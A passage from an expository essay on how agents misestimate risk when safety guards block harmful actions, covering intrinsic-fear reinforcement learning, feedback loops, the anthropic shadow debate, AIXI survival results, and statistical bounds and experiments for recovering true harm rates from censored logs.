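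Suppose deletions above some unknown size do harm, and there are 1,000 possible cutoffs. With true labels only, a learner can rule out half of the remaining cutoffs with each mistake, so it needs about 10 mistakes to find the right one. With replayed labels, an adversary can force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to the number of cutoffs. The learner's best strategy is then to start by calling every size harmless and to change only when a deletion it called harmless is labeled harmful. None of its earlier versions would have labeled that deletion harmful, so the label must be true. This is the worst case, and the number of mistakes grows much more slowly when cases arrive at random. But the strategy also depends on real harms appearing in the log, and a good guard prevents those harms.

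### Forgetting a danger by avoiding it

An agent can also lose evidence it once had about a danger. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied this in deep Q-networks (DQNs) in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first version 2016). These agents use a neural network to estimate the value of each action and train it on a store of past experience. An agent that learns to avoid a danger fills the store with safe experience. Eventually the network no longer rates the danger as bad, and the agent returns to it.

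A large penalty for accidents doesn't solve the problem, because the agent forgets the penalty along with the accident. Keeping all past experience doesn't fully solve it either, because accidents' share of the training data shrinks toward zero. An agent that stores the value of each state in a separate table entry avoids this kind of forgetting, but such a table is impractical in complex environments.

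To demonstrate the effect, Lipton and colleagues built a simple game called Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 left or right at each step, plus random noise. A higher position earns more reward, but going past either end is fatal. A good player would climb to a safe height and stay near it. The DQN soon learned to avoid the fall, but with further training it began to move right wherever it was, and it periodically died. In Cart-Pole, a standard task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, DQNs also kept failing at a constant rate.

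The proposed remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a catastrophe is only a few steps away. It keeps two separate stores. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the last few states before it go into a danger store, and earlier states go into a safe store. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each, however rare catastrophes become. The agent then learns the value of an action from

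reward + value of the best next action − λ × predicted danger,

where λ sets the strength of the fear.

In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, some agents failed often when the fear model predicted catastrophes only five steps ahead, which was too late to save the pole. The researchers extended the range to 20 steps for this reason. Replaying catastrophes more often to an ordinary DQN didn't help, which suggests that the agent needed a warning before the catastrophe as well as a memory of it.

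Results on three Atari games were more mixed. Agents with a fear model scored higher in all three and lost fewer lives in Asteroids, but in Seaquest they died about as often as ordinary DQNs. The paper suggests that those agents may have gained enough points to make losing lives worthwhile.

Lipton and colleagues also prove that fear lowers the average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters the danger zone. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a perfect fear model, the loss is at most λ times the share of time the best policy spends there. This guarantee is weak when λ is large. In Adventure Seeker λ was 40, so if the best policy spent 1 percent of its time in the danger zone, the bound on the loss would be 0.4.

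The fear model's output is also not a harm rate. Suppose 1 percent of an agent's states are dangerous, and the fear model is given a state with no features that indicate whether it is safe or dangerous. The right estimate is 1 percent, but a model trained on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states will output 50 percent. That may be useful as a warning, but an operator who read it as a probability would greatly overestimate the risk.

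The fear model also needs real catastrophes to learn from, so a guard that prevented every catastrophe would leave it with no examples of danger. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried supplying the examples from outside, as when parents warn a child about a hot stove. They gave a memory network 38 short sequences of steps towards a fatal event and 38 harmless ones. The agent then received a penalty whenever its last few observations were similar enough to the dangerous sequences. The simulated environment ended each episode at a fatal step or after 150 steps, and itself gave no penalty for dying.

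| Agent | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|
| No fear | 115.1 |
| Fear from single images | 60.8 |
| Fear from sequences, low threshold | 128.7 |
| Fear from sequences, middle threshold | 135.4 |
| Fear from sequences, high threshold | 108.0 |

With a low or middle threshold, the agents survived longer than those without fear. But they almost never reached the goal, and their average task reward was close to zero, compared with 0.77 for an earlier method that learned from an expert policy. Fear based on single images had the opposite of the intended effect because it imposed a small penalty nearly all the time, so the agent did better by dying early. The experiment shows that an agent can learn some avoidance from a few outside examples, without a fatal accident during training. It did not test whether the agent would remember the danger after a long period of safety.

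### Five kinds of feedback loop

Keeping dangerous examples in memory won't help if their outcomes were never logged, so it matters which part of the learning process a feedback loop affects. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five feedback loops by what a decision changes. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues developed the classification for automated decisions about people, but it also fits agents.

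| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Which cases come up next | An agent avoids the edge of a hill and stops meeting situations near it |
| Individual | The case's true characteristics | Repeated restarts make a server more fragile |
| Feature | The case's recorded characteristics | A loan changes a person's credit score |
| Model | Which outcomes enter the training data | A guard blocks a command, so nobody sees its result |
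| Outcome | The outcome itself | A driver brakes and prevents a crash |

Survivorship bias from blocked actions belongs to the model loop, and bias from averted harm belongs to the outcome loop. Forgetting begins in the sampling loop. Several loops can operate at once. In the lending simulation, for example, decisions changed credit scores and also determined which outcomes the bank saw.

Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop for a platform that recommends videos to two groups of users, one of them usually more interested in a particular video. In the model loop, the platform learned about a user's interest only after recommending the video. Its predictions soon became accurate for the more interested group but stayed poor for the other. Predictions for the less interested group eventually improved because a few of its members happened to have viewing histories that led the platform to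 recommend the video to them, which gave it some data on that group.

Retraining did not correct the error in the outcome loop. Recommending an item made a click 20 percent more likely, and not recommending it made one 20 percent less likely. The retrained model learned to predict clicks under these conditions, so its estimates of underlying interest settled about 0.2 too high for users who got the recommendation and 0.2 too low for those who did not. Every outcome in its data was genuine, so collecting more would not have helped.

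In the sampling loop, users who received no recommendation left the platform, and new users tended to resemble those who remained. One group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. The feature loop instead removed an initial measurement error as the platform collected better data on its users.

### Language-model agents

Experiments on language-model agents have tested only parts of this process. Nakayashiki's test of lessons from unlucky failures ended after a single choice. Cheng and colleagues' agents learned over a series of tasks, but they received official feedback on each one.

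Cursor's Composer went through real rounds of retraining and began to avoid risky edits, but a flaw in its reward caused this. The developers also tracked how often the model edited, not its estimates of the risk. None of these three studies compared an agent's risk estimates with known harm rates over repeated rounds while a guard blocked some of its actions. Support for the claim that such agents entrench their errors therefore comes mainly from theory and from experiments with simpler learners.

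The effect probably depends on how an agent stores its experience. A written note about an accident remains after many safe sessions unless something deletes or rewrites it, so an agent that relies on notes should be less likely to forget accidents than one whose network retrains on recent sessions. But notes don't help when an outcome was never recorded.

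## What can an agent infer about dangers that would have ended it?

Notes about past accidents can't help with an accident that destroys the agent along with its notes. Every surviving agent has a clean record.

Suppose 1,000 agents each face a 20 percent chance in every period of a disaster that destroys them. About 800 survive the first period, 640 survive the second, and 107 survive through the tenth. Each of the 107 has a record of ten periods without a disaster. If a survivor estimates the risk from the share of periods in its own record that had a disaster, its estimate will be zero.

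A Bayesian agent does better. Suppose it begins with a uniform prior, which treats every risk between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so its first estimate is 1/2. If the risk is r, the chance of surviving ten periods is (1 − r)^10. Updating the prior on ten survivals gives an estimate of 1/12, or 8.3 percent. That is well below the true risk of 20 percent, but the agent still assigns an 8.6 percent chance to the risk being 20 percent or more.

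The agent might instead argue that it was bound to find itself alive, because a destroyed agent observes nothing. On this view, the probability of what it observed is 1 whatever the risk, so it learns nothing about the risk from surviving ten periods, and its estimate stays at 1/2.

### Is survival evidence?

The first calculation treats survival as something that might not have happened, while the second takes it as given. To compare their forecasts, suppose 13,200 agents have risks spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, 1,200 of them survive ten periods, and 100 of those are lost in the eleventh, matching the first calculation's estimate of 1/12. Agents that kept their estimate at 1/2 would have expected to lose 600.

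The estimate of 1/12 is right on average because most agents with a high risk are gone by then, but it is too low for every survivor whose true risk is 20 percent. Raw frequencies mislead survivors, while a Bayesian with a suitable prior makes no systematic error across all the risks it might face. Some agents will always receive misleading evidence. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) notes that every ordinary Bayesian model allows for this, and that anthropic problems differ only in that the alternative data sets actually exist in other observers' memories.

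*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) tests the two views with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival is evidence, the player almost certainly holds the safer gun; otherwise, the player has no reason to prefer either gun for a second round. But players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who always switch survive about once in 1,000 games, because they are certain to use the dangerous gun once.

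Jonas Moss objected in the comments that people can observe only worlds in which they exist, so they should calculate probabilities only within those worlds. He compared this to a person who draws worlds at random but shows you only those with a blue sky. Crisford replied that nobody keeps drawing worlds until one contains you. Moss later withdrew the objection because it requires taking the player's existence for granted when the player learns about the guns, but not when the player decides what to do next.

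### The anthropic shadow

The view that survivors can't learn about such dangers from their own past comes mainly from research on human extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, consider a supervolcanic eruption that has probability P of occurring in some stretch of the past. If it occurs, humanity survives with probability Q. Given that humans exist today, the probability that the eruption occurred is

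PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Suppose the probability of an eruption, P, is 0.5 and the probability that a planet's inhabitants survive one, Q, is 0.1. Out of 200 planets, 100 have no eruption and 100 have one, which the inhabitants survive on 10 planets. So 10 of the 110 planets with surviving inhabitants, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true probability of an eruption, 1/2, is 5.5 times as high.

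Ćirković and colleagues call this ratio the overconfidence parameter. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They conclude that if an event is sure to wipe out humanity, we can't learn from the historical record how likely it is.

Hut and Rees argued in 1983 that particle accelerators were safe because cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. Ćirković and colleagues reject this argument because nobody could have observed the opposite outcome.

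### Thomas's reply

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this selection effect makes no difference to a correct risk estimate. He imagines Jack, a member of the nth generation on Earth, who knows how deadly eruptions are but not how often they happen. The geological record shows eruptions before a fraction f of past generations. Thomas argues that if n is large, Jack should believe the true eruption rate is close to f.

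1. **An ordinary coin.** Jacob flips a coin many times, and a share f of the flips land heads. He should become confident that the chance of heads is close to f.
2. **A barking dog.** Each time the coin lands heads, Jacob's dog may bark, with a known probability. It never does. Once Jacob knows the number of heads, the silence tells him nothing more about the coin, because the chance of silence depends only on how many heads the dog saw.
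3. **An observer on Mars.** Jill lives on Mars, where eruptions on Earth can't harm her. She learns how many eruptions Earth has had and that none was fatal. Eruptions correspond to heads and a fatal eruption to a bark, so she should also put the rate close to f.
4. **The survivor on Earth.** Jack and Jill know the same history. Jill could have discovered a fatal eruption and Jack could not, but their evidence about the eruption rate is the same, so their estimates should be too.

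If Jack knew that the true rate was 1/2, he should expect to find eruptions before only 1 in 11 generations, so the true rate would be 5.5 times the frequency he expects to find. It doesn't follow that he should multiply by 5.5 when he finds a frequency of 1 in 11 without knowing the true rate.

Suppose Jack looks back on 11 generations with one eruption, knows that 90 percent of eruptions are fatal, and compares eruption rates of 1/11 and 1/2 per generation. Survival through all 11 generations is 281 times as likely at the lower rate. Given survival, a record with exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as likely at the higher rate. Together, these favour the lower rate by 281 / 3.9, or about 72 to 1, which is the same ratio that one head in 11 coin flips would give for those two rates of heads.

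Thomas accuses defenders of the anthropic shadow of counting the factor of 3.9 and ignoring the 281. He calls this base-rate neglect, the mistake a doctor makes by interpreting a test result without considering how common the disease is.

Thomas finds the same omission in a 2019 estimate of natural extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival are about a million times more likely if the extinction risk is 1 in 100 million per year than if it is 7 in 100,000. The researchers worried that intelligent observers might need a long time to evolve, so that any observers would find a long safe period behind them even if the risk were high. They therefore repeated the comparison taking the existence of observers as given. In the extreme case where observers need the full 200,000 years to evolve, humanity's survival no longer favours the lower risk. Thomas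 argues that the existence of observers is itself evidence of low risk, and that including it restores the original ratio.

*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) tries to avoid survivorship bias by using the date of the Earth's formation. If planet-destroying catastrophes were common, observers would be more likely to find themselves on a planet that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom inferred from the Earth's late formation, with 95 percent confidence, that such catastrophes are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. According to Thomas, treating 13.7 billion years of survival as ordinary evidence gives a stronger bound of 4.5 billion years.

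His argument does not help an agent whose guard blocks dangerous actions. Jack's record is complete up to his own time, and a high eruption rate would probably have prevented him from existing. But a perfect guard produces the same clean log whether the agent's proposals are safe or deadly, so the log is not evidence for either. Thomas describes a similar case, in which a woman fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches no small fish, but she can infer little from this about how many are in the pond.

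### What might still support a shadow

The third step in Thomas's argument is disputable. Eruptions differ from coin flips because they affect how many people ever live. Someone who had forgotten who they were would have a 1 in 10 chance of being Jacob in a world of 10 people, but only 1 in 100 in a world of 100. Learning "I am Jacob" would favour the smaller world by a factor of ten, and anything that made the population smaller would seem more likely. Thomas answers that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, even if this has odd consequences for someone with no idea who they are. He expects this answer to be controversial.

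Crisford found that the anthropic shadow requires two assumptions. The first is that there are so many inhabited planets that some observers survive whatever the risk. The second is that you can think of yourself as a random member of a narrow reference class, the observers living at the same point in their planet's history as you.

Suppose every planet faces the same risk of destruction after its first period, and that risk is equally likely to be 50 or 10 percent. Each planet has the same population in every period it survives, and you are alive in the second period. The probability you should give to the higher risk depends on how you treat your own existence.

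| How you treat your existence | Probability that the risk is 50 percent |
|---|---|
| Survival is ordinary evidence | 36% |
| You are a random draw from everyone who ever lives | 41% |
| You are a random draw from everyone alive in the second period | 50% |

Only the last row gives the full anthropic shadow, in which you learn nothing from having survived. The extra caution in the second row comes from the doomsday argument, which holds that being early in history is more likely if few people will ever live. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* separates the two effects by dividing the probability of an observer's evidence into an existence term and a sampling term. The doomsday argument needs the sampling term, and the paper notes that Neal (2006) rejects it.

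Crisford considers the narrow reference class arbitrary. It is hard to say which moment in an alien civilisation's history corresponds to ours, and Bostrom himself has argued that scientists should distrust anthropic conclusions that depend heavily on the reference class. A software agent seldom has this problem, because its operator can count how many copies started and how many are still running. If such an agent ignored its own survival, it would make the same mistake as the player who switches guns.

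### A learner that grows sure of its survival

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a result that at first seems to contradict Thomas. They study AIXI, an idealized agent that no real computer could run. It considers a class of possible environments that includes every computable one, and initially gives simpler ones more weight. At each step it chooses an action and then expects an observation. In some environments the probabilities of all possible observations add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.8, there is a 0.2 chance that no observation comes, which the paper treats as the agent's death.

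Each risky environment has a safe twin, in which the probabilities of the outcomes the agent survives are scaled up to total 1. When the agent survives a step that has death probability d in the risky environment, the odds it gives that environment over the twin are multiplied by 1 − d. Only the agent's own death could raise these odds, and it can't learn from that. With a 20 percent risk of death per step, an agent that starts with even odds favours the safe twin by 9.3 to 1 after surviving ten steps.

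The paper also proves that AIXI's estimate of the chance of dying at the next step tends to zero, whatever the true chance. Both results assume that the true environment and its safe twin are among those the agent considers. The second result also requires the true environment to be computable and depends on AIXI's particular prior. This result describes an agent that keeps surviving, which may be very unlikely. With a 20 percent chance of dying at each step, only about two agents in ten billion would reach step 100.

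The theorem is compatible with Thomas's argument because it assumes a risky environment and describes only the survivors, while Thomas asks what to believe when the risk is unknown. Suppose 1,000 agents live in the risky environment and 1,000 in the safe twin. After ten steps, 107 of the first group and all of the second remain. Every survivor is 90 percent sure that its environment is safe, and 90 percent of them are right. However, survival won't correct a prior that gives too much weight to safe environments.

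AIXI lowers its estimate of a risk only if it has taken that risk and survived. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can either stay where it is, which is always safe, or jump off a cliff and die. It never jumps. Staying is equally safe whether jumping is deadly or harmless, so the agent's experience gives it no reason to favour the hypothesis that jumping is harmless. It may go on believing, correctly, that the jump is deadly.

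Even an agent with an accurate risk estimate may give too little weight to its own death. Martin and colleagues show that, for AIXI, death is equivalent to receiving zero reward. A version of AIXI that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death when rewards are positive and seeks it when they are all negative.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in agents that stop when their budget runs out. In one example, an assistant has 10 points of a user's patience left and one answer to give. A very detailed answer earns 10 points with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise, an average of 4.5. A moderate answer earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, an average of 7. But the assistant can't lose more than the 10 points it has, so for it the detailed answer averages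 9 and the moderate one 8, and it picks the detailed one. If it learned from its own totals, it would record a loss of 100 as a loss of 10.

### Near misses and lesser harms

Disasters that the agent survives can tell it more than a clean record. Ćirković and colleagues model this with a probability α that a disaster occurs in a period and a probability β that a disaster is fatal. The probability that an agent survives N periods with k disasters in its record is

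[N! / (k! (N − k)!)] × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k.

If every value of α and β is equally likely at first, an agent that has survived ten periods should make the following estimates.

| Disasters survived | Chance of a disaster per period | Chance that a disaster is fatal | Chance of destruction per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 50% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 50% | 14.3% | 7.1% |
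| 10 | 91.7% | 8.3% | 7.6% |

Without any near misses, the agent learns nothing about how deadly disasters are. Each near miss raises its estimate of how often disasters happen and lowers its estimate of how deadly they are. Here the first effect is stronger, so near misses raise the estimated chance of destruction. A near miss should lower that estimate if the agent already knows how often disasters happen, and raise it if the agent already knows how deadly they are, as Jack does. One survived eruption in 11 generations, with 90 percent of eruptions fatal, suggests about an 8 percent chance of a fatal eruption per generation.

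The model assumes that α and β stay constant and that survived and fatal disasters are of the same kind, with only chance separating them. If an operator cut the power just in time, the near miss is evidence of how deadly such events are when an operator is watching. The agent must also record the event as a near miss rather than as another safe outcome, which is how averted crashes appear in driving logs.

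Humanity may have come close to extinction. Ćirković and colleagues cite research suggesting that the Toba eruption, about 74,000 years ago, may have reduced the human population to around 1,000.

Lesser harms are more common than near misses, but using them requires a stronger assumption. Suppose an agent has caused 100 outages of at least a minute, 10 of which lasted at least ten minutes. If the pattern continues, it should expect about one outage in 100 to last at least 100 minutes. But large outages may have different causes, such as a lost backup, so the pattern may not hold for outages longer than any the agent has recorded. Ćirković and colleagues see the same difficulty in estimating the rate of giant asteroid impacts from smaller craters, because it is unclear where the extrapolation should start.

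### What other agents' records add

A survivor can learn much more if it finds out how many agents started. If 107 of 1,000 remain after ten periods, the risk that best fits the numbers is 20 percent per period. The survivor could not learn this from the logs of the other 106 survivors, because none of those logs contains a fatal event.

How the records were chosen also matters. In an example from Thomas, a man seeks out ten people aged 100 who follow a Mediterranean diet. None has died of a heart attack, but he would have found such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Similarly, ten clean logs are strong evidence of safety if an operator chose the agents before they started, but almost no evidence if the operator chose them from those still running.

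The other agents must also face a similar risk. The Moon preserves craters much better than the Earth does, and no impact there would have prevented humans from evolving. But Ćirković and colleagues point out that researchers can't yet date large numbers of lunar craters precisely, and that most of the big ones come from an unusual period of heavy bombardment about four billion years ago, so an average over all of them would not give today's rate. Astronomers can observe exploding stars in other galaxies similar to our own, where the explosions don't harm observers on Earth.

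## How can the bias be detected?

The usual test of a model, which compares its predictions with outcomes held back from training, can't reveal survivorship bias. An agent that has learned a harm rate of 1.16 percent from one part of its log will find about 1.16 percent in the other part too, because the guard filtered both in the same way. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same obstacle for systems meant to help judges or doctors, where the evaluation data come from the decision process that the new system should improve.

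### Two worlds with the same log

In the example of 1,000 proposed actions, the guard blocked 135. The other 865 ran, and 10 of them did harm. Two very different situations could have produced this log.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that ran | 865 | 865 |
| Harms in the log | 10 | 10 |
| Blocked actions | 135 | 135 |
| Blocked actions that would have done harm | 0 | 135 |
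| Harm rate in the log | 1.16% | 1.16% |
| True harm rate | 1.0% | 14.5% |

The two logs can also match in every other detail, including the commands, the times and the guard's explanations, because nothing in them depends on what a blocked command would have done. A test that uses only the log therefore gives the same answer in both worlds. That answer can't be right in both, because the log's figure is slightly too high in the first world and far too low in the second.

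The two worlds are the extremes that the log allows, since either none or all of the blocked actions were harmful. With b as the share of blocked proposals and p as the harm rate in the log, the true harm rate h satisfies

(1 − b) × p ≤ h ≤ (1 − b) × p + b.

For the example, this gives the range from 1.0 to 14.5 percent. Its width is b, or 13.5 percentage points, however long the log.

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses simulated populations to separate this gap from ordinary sampling error. The study calculated a range for a model's average error on the worst quarter of its predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average width of that range fell from 0.614 with 1,000 cases to 0.147 with 100,000, and would still be 0.095 with unlimited data.

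A log may not be enough to tell which of two risk models is better. In an example from Mansouri, only a quarter of the outcomes are visible, and half of those are harmful. One model labels every case harmless and the other labels every case harmful, so each is wrong in half of the visible cases. If all the hidden cases are harmless, the first model is wrong in 12.5 percent of all cases and the second in 87.5 percent. If all the hidden cases are harmful, these figures are reversed.

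### Narrowing the range

Only information or assumptions from outside the log can narrow the range. If the guard does at least as well as chance, the blocked actions are no safer than the others, which raises the lower limit from 1.0 to 1.16 percent. Knowing how often the guard catches harmful actions helps more. If it misses one in ten, the 10 harms in the log represent 100 harmful proposals. If a controlled test showed that the guard catches between 80 and 92 percent of harmful actions, the harm rate would be between 5.0 and 12.5 percent, provided the guard did equally well on real commands.

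Mansouri instead limits how much the hidden cases may differ from the visible ones. Among cases with the same recorded features, the odds of harm for hidden cases must be between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds for visible cases. When Γ is 1, the odds are the same. For the running example, this gives the following limits.

| Γ | Range for the true harm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16% |
| 2 | 1.08% to 1.31% |
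| 10 | 1.02% to 2.4% |
| 171 | 1.0% to 10.0% |
| No limit | 1.0% to 14.5% |

The true rate is 10 percent, so the range includes it only if Γ is at least 171. That is because the odds of harm are 2 to 1 among the blocked actions and 1 to 85.5 among those that ran. For a guard that catches a share r of harmful actions and wrongly stops a share f of harmless ones, the ratio of these odds is

r × (1 − f) / [f × (1 − r)].

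The value is about 1,200 at the error rates that Anthropic published for Claude Code's reviewing program. Mansouri uses values of 2 and 3 in experiments on loans. An operator who used 2 or 3 for a good guard would get a range too narrow to include the true risk.

One of these experiments shows what happens when Γ is too low. Mansouri took loans with known repayment outcomes and hid about 55 percent of the outcomes in a way that required a Γ of 3, repeating the procedure 20 times for several models. With any tested Γ below 2, no calculated range contained the true value. With a Γ of 3, 11 to 14 of the 20 ranges contained it, and 19 or 20 did when the ranges also allowed for sampling error. With a Γ of 1, the method also ranked models too readily, ranking all 120 pairs and getting 16 wrong.

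*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range when the people who made the decisions may have used unrecorded information. An exact answer requires stronger assumptions, which in this paper are unconfoundedness and coverage.

### Adding noise to the estimates

An operator who can't measure the error in a risk estimate may still be able to find out whether the estimate influences its own future values. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues developed a method for this at Google (*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, 2013).

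*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) gives an example of the problem. A model predicts whether a search query has commercial intent, partly from the price of advertising clicks. Another team uses the predictions to fetch more advertisements for commercial queries. This increases competition between advertisers and raises click prices, which in turn raises the model's estimates of commercial intent for those queries.

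Today's and tomorrow's predictions would be similar even without such a loop, so a correlation between them proves little. Wager and colleagues therefore add a small random number ν to each prediction before anyone uses it. In the simplest version of their model,

tomorrow's prediction = prediction without feedback + β × (today's prediction + ν).

Because ν is random, it is unrelated to trends, the true situation and today's prediction. So if tomorrow's predictions tend to be higher where ν was higher, today's predictions must have influenced them. The slope β is the covariance of tomorrow's prediction with ν, divided by the variance of ν. A slope of 0.3 means that raising today's prediction by 10 points raises tomorrow's by 3.

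The standard error of the estimated slope is about

σ / (σν × √n),

where σ is the natural standard deviation of tomorrow's predictions, σν is that of the added noise, and n is the number of predictions. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 risk estimates with a natural standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the operator adds noise of 1 point. The standard error is 0.1, so a slope of 0.3 would stand out but a slope of 0.1 would not. The operator could cut the error to 0.02 by using 250,000 estimates or noise of 5 points. A cheaper way is to subtract the part of tomorrow's estimate that today's estimate already predicts. If that leaves a natural variation of 2 points, the standard error also falls to 0.02.

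More noise makes the feedback loop easier to measure but the estimates worse. Chamandy and colleagues simulated a year of weekly predictions with a slope of 0.3 and used the measured slope to remove the feedback. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 worked well. With 0.1, the correction was erratic, and with 1.3, early predictions were poor and later ones did not improve enough to make up for it. When the estimates are of risk, noise can lead to physical harm, because an estimate pushed below the agent's cutoff makes the agent take an action it would have avoided.

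The pilot study used a classifier from a search engine, but the feedback was artificial. Wager and colleagues took about 100,000 records from historical logs and used half to fit the classifier. They then applied about six rules to the other half. These rules raised some of a record's features when the classifier's prediction for that record was high. Over five simulated periods, the method recovered the general shape of the feedback, even though the rules did not fit the method's equations. It also recovered the feedback in six simpler simulations, including one with no feedback. The pilot therefore shows that the method can find a feedback loop of a realistic size, but not that the live search engine had one.

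A feedback loop between risk estimates and outcomes doesn't prove that the estimates are wrong. Suppose a high estimate prompts an operator to back up the data, so that a deletion would be a nuisance rather than a disaster. The next day's estimate is lower because of the backup, and both estimates are correct. Pagan and colleagues conclude from their classification of feedback loops that they can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce biases. They add that engineers who study dynamical systems don't always regard feedback as undesirable.

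Failing to measure a loop doesn't prove that the estimate is accurate either. If an agent estimates a risk at 10 percent and runs an action only below 5 percent, noise of 1 point will change its decision about once in 3.5 million cases. The slope will be close to zero, even though the agent's mistake may be permanent. The same happens when a guard blocks 90 percent of harmful actions regardless of the agent's estimates. Small noise works best where a small change in the estimate changes what happens next, so it is poorly suited to detecting the most entrenched errors, which small changes cannot correct.

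The agent's own memory can cause false alarms. Wager and colleagues study a model whose internal settings stay fixed while its inputs change. An agent that writes today's noisy estimate into its notes and averages it with tomorrow's evidence will carry the noise forward, even if nothing outside the agent has reacted to it. The operator can prevent this by adding the noise only to the copy of the estimate that controls the agent's actions.

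### Assigning predictions at random

A more drastic experiment replaces each prediction with one of two chosen at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) do this in *Actions Have Consequences* to test whether a prediction changes the outcome it predicts, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake. They compare the outcomes of cases given one prediction with those of cases given the other.

Comparing cases that a real model classified as dangerous with those it classified as safe would constantly give false alarms. With any useful model, the first group is more dangerous on average, so the groups would differ even if nobody had read the predictions.

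Let α₀ and α₁ be the harm rates under the two predictions. For the usual 5 percent significance level, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

If a warning cuts the harm rate from 10 to 5 percent, N is about 213. If it cuts the rate only to 9 percent, N is about 6,600. At these sizes, the average result just reaches significance, so a test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80 percent chance of finding it requires roughly twice as many cases.

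Gower-Winter and Krempl also applied the test to real records from a Japanese fashion site that had placed recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. Position affected clicks in the men's section, but so weakly that the test detected the effect in only 52 percent of samples of 100,000 records. In the women's section, where the full data showed no effect, the test gave a false positive in at most 4.2 percent of samples.

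The method can also miss effects that cancel out. If warnings help careful operators as much as they distract careless ones, the overall harm rate doesn't change. The larger problem is ethical, because random assignment means telling some people that a dangerous action is safe.

### Comparing guards of different strictness

An operator can learn more by assigning each task at random to one of two guards. Suppose one is the strict guard of the running example and the other is a laxer guard that blocks half of the harmful actions and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Each guard reviews 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are harmful.

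| | Strict guard | Laxer guard |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked actions | 135 | 59 |
| Actions that ran | 865 | 941 |
| Harms in the log | 10 | 50 |
| Harm rate in the log | 1.16% | 5.3% |
| Range for the true harm rate | 1.0% to 14.5% | 5.0% to 10.9% |

If both guards blocked without regard to danger, the two logs would have about the same harm rate. The difference here is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At least one guard must be removing dangerous cases from its log.

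Research on bail uses the same idea. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) describes a 2017 study in which Lakkaraju and colleagues used the near-random assignment of defendants to judges to compare an algorithm's recommendations with human decisions. Lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges might have detained, so the lenient judges' records include outcomes that are missing from those of stricter judges.

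Chen and colleagues set out the conditions for such comparisons:

- The guards must differ in how often they block similar actions.
- The choice of guard must be unrelated to the danger of the action, once recorded features are taken into account. Random assignment ensures this.
- The guard must affect the recorded outcome only by deciding whether the action runs.

Under these conditions, both guards face the same true harm rate, apart from chance, so that rate must lie where the two ranges overlap, between 5.0 and 10.9 percent. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, the rate lies between the highest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits, and that no method can narrow this range further without additional assumptions.

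In this example the laxer guard alone gives the same range, but guards with different weaknesses can give a narrower range together than any of them gives alone. A third guard that blocks 20 of the harmful actions and 60 of the harmless ones would give a range of 8.0 to 16.0 percent by itself. Combining it with the other two would narrow the range to between 8.0 and 10.9 percent.

### The temptation of an exact answer

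There is also a formula that gives a single number. For two guards, it divides the difference in harms per proposal by the difference in the share of proposals that ran:

(5.0 − 1.0) / (94.1 − 86.5) = 52.6 percent.

This is more than five times the true rate and far outside the range the same data allow. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula works only if the hidden information that makes the guards differ about an action is unrelated to whether the action is harmful. This condition fails here because the guards differ mainly in how many dangerous actions they catch. It would hold if the laxer guard let through extra actions at random.

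The 52.6 percent is useful to an operator considering a switch to the laxer guard if that guard allows everything the strict one allows. The switch would then release 76 extra actions, 40 of which do harm.

Economists call this assumption monotonicity. Among judges, it means that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge releases. Judges often violate it because they disagree about who is dangerous, and not only about how much danger to accept. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example with three judges who decide whether people were negligent. The first finds 95 percent of negligent people and 5 percent of careful people liable, while the third finds 55 and 45 percent liable. The first judge looks stricter because he finds 59 percent of all people liable and the third finds 51 percent, but he is only more accurate.

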